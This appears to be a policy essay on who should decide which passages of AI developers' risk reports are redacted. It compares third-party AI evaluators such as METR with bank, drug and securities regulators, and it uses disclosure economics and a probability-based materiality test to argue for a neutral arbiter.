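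Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic's models, is further from the banking model. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The announcement acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Bank examiners have published manuals, a common rating scale and far more people. METR has about 35 employees, by Gyges's account, while Anthropic has thousands.

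Ownership of the findings is the one respect in which METR's arrangement serves the public better. METR publishes its conclusions routinely, and a bank examiner almost never does. But a bank regulator keeps the full record and can share it with other regulators, whereas White could decline to give MPs the complete METR report because Anthropic controls the facts in it. (MPs might not get a bank's examination report either, since British law makes it a crime for regulators to disclose most confidential information about firms. They can, however, summon the regulator and ask whether it is doing its job.)

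Britain's "skilled person" review of banks is a closer precedent for METR than the resident examiner is. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can order a review of a bank by a skilled person, usually an accounting or consulting firm. The regulator sets the questions and either appoints the reviewer or approves the bank's choice. The bank must cooperate and normally pays. It can comment on a draft, but it can't stop the report from reaching the regulator.

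## Who should decide what is material

AI evaluators have less protection than Britain's skilled persons. If METR wants to publish a non-public fact about a developer's models, the developer can block it. The arrangements in AI, medicine and finance differ most in who makes the final decision about disclosure and in whether anyone outside the company has read the disputed passage.

### The cases side by side

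| Case | Who proposes the cut | Who sees the original | Who outside management can overrule | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, 2025 | Google | Google's staff | Nobody | None, except differences between versions |
| Anthropic's pilot risk report, 2025 | Anthropic | METR | Nobody | Marked cuts and METR's published opinion |
| METR's gpt-oss review, 2025 | OpenAI | METR | Nobody | A footnote by METR |
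| Four-company pilot, 2026 | Each company, for its own facts | METR | Nobody | One summary statement for all four |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic | METR | Nobody | A table describing what is missing |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce and a board committee | Perhaps the board committee | Transluce's account of refusals and their effect |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The attorney general, after obtaining it | A court | A stated reason, and an original kept for five years |
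| EU code of practice | The developer, for the public summary | The AI Office | Nobody, for the public summary | A full report at the Office, perhaps no public mark |
| European drug trial reports | The company | The EMA | The EMA, then the EU's courts | Labelled cuts and published rejection rates |
| Contracts filed with the SEC since 2019 | The company | SEC staff, on request | SEC staff | Brackets and a notice on the first page |
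| American bank examinations | Nobody, because the law keeps findings secret | Examiners and the bank's directors | The agency | Usually none |

The regimes for European medicines and American banks are the strictest, though the EMA publishes almost all of a clinical report and bank examiners publish almost nothing. Both regimes are strict because the overseer routinely gets the full record, without first having to suspect a problem, and the company can't overrule the overseer. A company that refuses to comply also risks losing something essential, such as permission to sell a drug or a banking licence.

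The EMA also requires the company to justify each redaction separately, as the SEC did for contracts until 2019. Europe's AI Office now routinely receives much of the record and can fine developers that answer its questions incompletely. METR has seen about as much of Anthropic's record, but only because Anthropic agreed.

### Why voluntary disclosure does not settle the matter

According to a well-known economic argument, companies will disclose bad news without this supervision. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if sellers can prove the quality of a product, buyers should assume the worst of a seller who stays silent, so nearly every seller will disclose it.

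Kevin Smith of Stanford illustrates the reasoning with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. He supposes that grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0 and that at first only students above 3.8 disclose theirs. An employer will then assume that a student who doesn't disclose has an average of about 2.9, the middle of the remaining range. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now do better by disclosing. Once they do, the average among the remaining students falls to 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst student withholds their grades.

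If AI developers behaved like this, overseers could treat a missing test result as a bad one and would rarely be wrong. But the argument assumes that readers know the developer has a result, that publishing it has no downside, and that readers draw the right conclusion when the developer withholds it.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained why managers might withhold news that rivals couldn't use. His answer, in Smith's account, is that some managers have no news and can't prove it, so those with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) developed the mathematics and found that managers disclose only some of their news.

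Suppose there are 100 developers whose safety scores range evenly from 0 to 100, with higher scores being safer. Fifty have an innocent reason for silence, such as not having run the test, and can't prove it. The other fifty know their scores, and each publishes only if its score is better than the one readers would assign to silence. Call that assigned score T. Among the fifty who know, T/2 developers score below T and stay silent, and their average is T/2. The innocent fifty average 50. If readers reason correctly, T equals the average of everyone who is silent:

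T = (50 × 50 + T/2 × T/2) / (50 + T/2)

This simplifies to T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, so T is about 41. About 29 developers publish and 71 don't, and 21 of those 71 are hiding a score below 41. Even perfectly sceptical readers can do no better than give all 71 a score of 41, which is too low on average for the developers that are hiding nothing and much too high for one that scored 5.

If only ten of the 100 had an innocent reason, the cutoff would fall to about 24. A rule that requires developers to run a standard test, or to register it beforehand, therefore makes silence more informative even if it doesn't require them to publish the result.

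Publication costs also stop the unravelling. In a model that Smith attributes to Robert Verrecchia, everyone knows that the company has the information, but disclosing it is costly. If publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, publishing a score of T is worth T − 10, while staying silent is worth T/2, the average score below T. The two are equal when T is 20, so every developer below 20 stays silent. Smith thinks costs explain redacted contracts better than ignorance does, because a company knows what its own contract says. Likewise, readers who see a black bar in a risk report know that the developer has the information, but not whether it is a trade secret, a bad result or both.

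Readers can also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. One player learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it, but could not lie about it. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. Nobody had an innocent reason for silence, so unravelling should have been almost complete.

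Players showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the guesser to respond, and on average these expectations were accurate. Many guessers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback about their mistakes.

Readers of system cards get little feedback of this kind, since they seldom learn what an omitted test showed. If readers in the example assumed that every silent developer had scored 50, all 25 developers that knew they had scored below 50 would hide their scores. Readers would then credit those developers with 50 when their average was 25. Professional evaluators are surely warier than laboratory volunteers, but system cards are also for customers, journalists and legislators. A VoxEU column on this research recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence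 means. In AI, the most useful help would come from someone who has read the original and can say whether the omissions matter.

### When a duty to disclose discourages looking

Requiring developers to disclose the risks they find can give them a reason to avoid looking for risks. In June 2025, METR published a preliminary note on what companies should share. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* reports that METR acknowledged this possibility in the note.

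When disclosure is voluntary, a developer loses little by running one more test, because it can withhold a bad result. Suppose instead that it must publish every result, and it thinks a certain test has a 20% chance of revealing a dangerous ability. If the resulting delay would cost $100 million, running the test has an expected cost of $20 million, while skipping it costs nothing unless someone is later hurt.

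A law can require the test as well as disclosure of its results, so that skipping the test is also a violation. This should work for standard tests, which a regulator can list. It works much less well for unplanned experiments researchers run out of curiosity, and such experiments are often how people discover problems nobody thought to list.

METR's note also proposed tiers of disclosure, in which some information goes only to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. A confidential tier reduces the penalty for finding something bad, since the finding doesn't immediately become public. It can't remove the penalty entirely, because a regulator that learns of a danger may act on it, as the public would want.

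### Materiality as a change of decision

Whoever decides what developers must hand over needs a workable test of what is material. They can use simple probability to work out when a missing fact would change an overseer's decision.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and would order extra safeguards if the chance were above 20%. The developer has removed a passage from its report. The passage's strength as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result it describes would be if the model had crossed the threshold than if it hadn't. To update its estimate, the regulator would convert the 10% chance to odds of 1 to 9 and multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio.

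- With a ratio of 4, the odds become 4 to 9, or 31%. The regulator would act, so the passage is material.
- With a ratio of 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 9, or 14%. The regulator would not act, so the passage is not material by itself.
- Three independent passages with a ratio of 1.5 multiply to 3.375. The odds become 3.375 to 9, or 27%, and the regulator would act.

A careful and honest reviewer who judged those three passages one at a time would approve all three cuts. The regulator would then leave the safeguards off when the full evidence warranted them. Judging materiality passage by passage can therefore fail even when each judgment is correct.

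If the developer publishes two of the three passages, the regulator will be at exactly 20%, just short of acting. The third passage then becomes material, even though its wording hasn't changed.

The three passages must also be independent. If they describe the same experiment in different words, they count only once and the chance stays at 14%. Withheld evidence can also be reassuring. A fourth passage with a ratio of 0.5 would lower the chance from 27% to 16%, so a reviewer who restored only the alarming passages would mislead the regulator. Only someone who has read all the withheld material can judge whether the passages are independent and whether together they raise or lower the chance.

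The answer also depends on what the overseer might do. A regulator that needs 20% to order safeguards might send a list of questions at 12%, and a single passage with a ratio of 1.5 is material to that smaller decision. Evaluators spend much of their time deciding what to ask next, so they need nearly everything. A legislature deciding whether to regulate at all usually needs less detail, but it still needs any evidence that would change its vote.

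Real overseers don't have such precise numbers, and two competent people could easily disagree about whether a ratio is 1.5 or 3. The method is still useful because an overseer who uses it has to say in advance what it might do and how sure it would have to be before acting. A developer can't sensibly judge what is material to Parliament or the AI Office without knowing this.

Existing practice accounts unevenly for the cumulative effect of redactions. Anthropic's policy uses the right test, which is whether the cuts *together* prevent a reader from assessing the report. In its spring pilot, METR stated that no other redacted information was "important to our conclusions". METR presumably considered the missing details as a group, but the statement would also be true if it had found each one unimportant separately. A few words in future statements could clarify this.

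### What is material and what may be published

Deciding whether a passage is material requires knowing how an overseer might use it. Whether to publish it is a separate decision that depends on what rivals and attackers might do with it. A passage can easily be both material and dangerous to publish, in which case the right course is to give it to an overseer in confidence.

White gave a House of Commons committee a reason against publishing METR's full report as if it were also a reason to withhold it from the committee. Byrne then asked for a confidential copy, which could be provided without publishing the report.

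Reviewers can mostly judge harm from publication one passage at a time, as the EMA does. They also have to watch for details that are harmless separately but together reveal a method.

When material evidence is too dangerous to publish, the public can often see a substitute. Similarly, under the US Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge may let prosecutors in a criminal case replace a classified document with a summary, or with an admission of the facts it would prove, if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. A good substitute in a risk report would lead readers to the same conclusion as the original. In the example above, an evaluator could write that the withheld passages together make it about three times as likely that the model has crossed the threshold. Attackers and rivals would learn nothing from this about how the model works.

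Cotra would want much more than a substitute. She argues that the study of how people might lose control of AI is at an early stage and has no settled methods for measuring the risk. She thinks the industry will eventually need shared technical standards, and that people can't begin to discuss standards without a common understanding of the current risks and what companies are doing about them.

Even if companies exchanged evidence privately, outside scientists would not see it. Cotra wants them involved partly because a catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, while they have much less to gain from faster progress than a company's employees do. She expects standards written with their help to balance safety and speed differently.

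If Cotra is right, the decision-based test is too narrow for deciding what to publish. A result that doesn't change any regulator's decision this year may still help a scientist discover that a widely used evaluation doesn't work.

Anthropic's argument about speeding up rivals depends on the public being worse off when AI companies move faster. In most industries it would be a weak reason for secrecy, because society often gains when competitors learn from one another. Smith notes that disclosure can have such benefits even when it costs the company money. Someone who thinks the AI race is dangerous should take the argument seriously, but it also suits Anthropic commercially, so an outsider ought to check each use of it.

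Much of this disagreement depends on what a rival would copy. Cotra wants companies to describe their safety practices, such as monitoring and alignment training, in enough detail for competitors to reproduce them, which would mostly make other models safer. In November, Anthropic cut material on how fast its research was improving and why, which competitors could use to make their models more capable. Both sides could therefore be right about different parts of the same report. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to work around redactions of intellectual property, so her position allows some cuts, but probably not the removal of most of the best evidence.

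### Leaving the decision to the developer

The developer knows its own evidence best. It can tell which details rivals already have, which result came from a faulty test, and which harmless-looking number would reveal a training method. It can also decide quickly. Anyone else making the decision will have to start from the developer's proposal, because nobody else can identify the secrets as well.

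A developer is a poor final judge of what is material, both because it profits from a favourable report and because it usually doesn't know how sure a regulator would have to be before acting. Dye's model also predicts that companies will withhold bad results without lying, so honest staff wouldn't solve the problem.

### Leaving it to the evaluator

An evaluator that has read everything can judge how the pieces of evidence fit together. In its May review of a section of Anthropic's risk report, METR also showed that it will criticise a developer in public.

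But an evaluator often rules only on the cuts that a developer proposes. For the same section, METR also had a private supplement from Anthropic, which contained an internal review of the report, some results of monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating research, and the staff survey questions. Anthropic had never put this material in the report, so an evaluator with authority only over redactions could not have ordered its release.

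Secrecy also makes it harder for an evaluator's own staff to check its rulings. Because of METR's precautions against leaks, most of its staff can't point out when the researchers on an assessment have misjudged a passage. And an evaluator naturally asks whether a fact matters to its own conclusions, so METR may not know which facts would change a minister's mind.

Evaluators should advise on what is material and be free to publish that advice. They should not also make the final decision while developers control their access, because that would be more responsibility than a small organisation can handle.

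### Leaving it to a regulator

A regulator is in the best position to say what is material to its own decisions. It also sees reports from every developer, so it can notice when four of them describe a test that the fifth doesn't mention. Its staff have a legal duty of secrecy, and it can punish a developer that gives a false answer.

But a public body without legal powers is in much the same position as an evaluator. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute for testing. Anthropic could refuse even though the institute is part of the government.

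Regulators with real powers may lack the staff to read what they receive, and they can be wrong, as the EMA probably was about Tamiflu's effect on complications. They also have their own reasons for secrecy. A published record of warnings about a model would show how long the regulator had waited to act on them, as the Federal Reserve's files on Silicon Valley Bank did. A government that wants its companies to beat foreign competitors may also be reluctant to publicise their failures. So a regulator should decide what it needs to see, but someone else should be able to review what it keeps from the public.

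### A neutral arbiter with the tools of a court

Courts often have to rule on documents that one side can't see, and they have developed ways to do it. In the early 1970s Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked the US Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The government refused, explaining only in general terms why the law exempted the documents. The appeals court in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973) thought this unfair, because Vaughn couldn't argue about documents he hadn't read and the judge would have had to search through them without his help. It told the government to link each withheld part to a specific justification in an itemised list, which lawyers still call a Vaughn index.

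A judge in such a case may also read the documents in private (*in camera* inspection), and the agency must justify keeping them secret.

The alternative that Byrne offered Anthropic in his first letter, as Faisal describes it, was very close to an index. An index for an AI report might look like this, with invented entries:

| Withheld item | Developer's reason | When the reason lapses | Evaluator's view |
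|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the next model's test scores | Reveals release plans | When the model comes out | Material |
| Annual rate of algorithmic progress | Shows rivals how much they could gain | After two years | Material in combination with the forecast |
| Name of a data supplier | Contract forbids disclosure | When the contract ends | Not material |

The third column would improve on current practice. Developers seldom say when a secret will no longer need protecting, so a redaction that was reasonable when it was made can stay in place for years out of habit.

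An arbiter for AI reports could be a retired judge with a technical adviser, appointed by a public body and paid from a levy on all large developers. The procedure might run as follows:

1. The developer gives the arbiter and the evaluator the complete text, with its proposed cuts marked, and publishes an index of them.
2. The evaluator says which cuts are material, separately or together, and to what kind of decision.
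3. The arbiter reads the disputed passages in private, along with a random sample of the undisputed ones.
4. For each passage, the arbiter orders publication, a substitute, confidential disclosure to named overseers, or continued secrecy, and publishes as much of the reasoning as possible.
5. Either side can appeal to a court within a few days.

Having an arbiter review disputed cuts could work better than the court procedure it imitates. Someone suing for government files has to argue without seeing what was withheld, whereas the evaluator has read the disputed passages and can tell the arbiter why they matter. It would also be less awkward for an evaluator such as METR to call a cut material if overruling the developer were someone else's job.

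An arbiter might also have the same problems as courts. American judges usually defer to the government when it says that disclosure would harm national security, and an arbiter without much technical knowledge might defer in the same way to a developer that says disclosure would help its rivals. The adviser would help with this, provided that they weren't hoping to work for a developer later. Lawsuits over government files can also take years, and a ruling that slow would be of little use if the developer had already replaced the model.

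Reviewing only a sample of the documents can save time. In a case about the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, a judge appointed an outside lawyer as special master to review a sample of a very large set of documents. An appeals court allowed this in 1988. A strict deadline would also help with AI reports. If an arbiter had ten working days to decide and the regulator received the disputed passages in the meantime, the developer would gain nothing by stalling.

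An arbiter can't rule on a bad test result that the developer leaves out of both the report and the index. The developer would therefore have to certify that the index is complete, with penalties for a false certification, and employees who report omissions would need protection. Registering the main tests in advance would give the arbiter a list to check the index against.

Anthropic and METR could try this without a law by naming an arbiter in their next agreement. The first few rulings would show how often an independent reader agrees that a redaction was necessary, a figure nobody has yet for AI. But a developer that disliked a ruling could decline to renew the agreement, so a voluntary arbiter would face some of the same pressure as a voluntary evaluator. A lasting version needs a law requiring developers to take part.

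Even a statute might not settle disputes with legislatures, because Parliament is unlikely to let an outside arbiter decide which papers its committees may send for. In Byrne's case an arbiter could only advise MPs on which of the missing passages bear on their work. Once a neutral reader had narrowed the request, it would be harder for Anthropic to refuse it or for the committee to demand everything.
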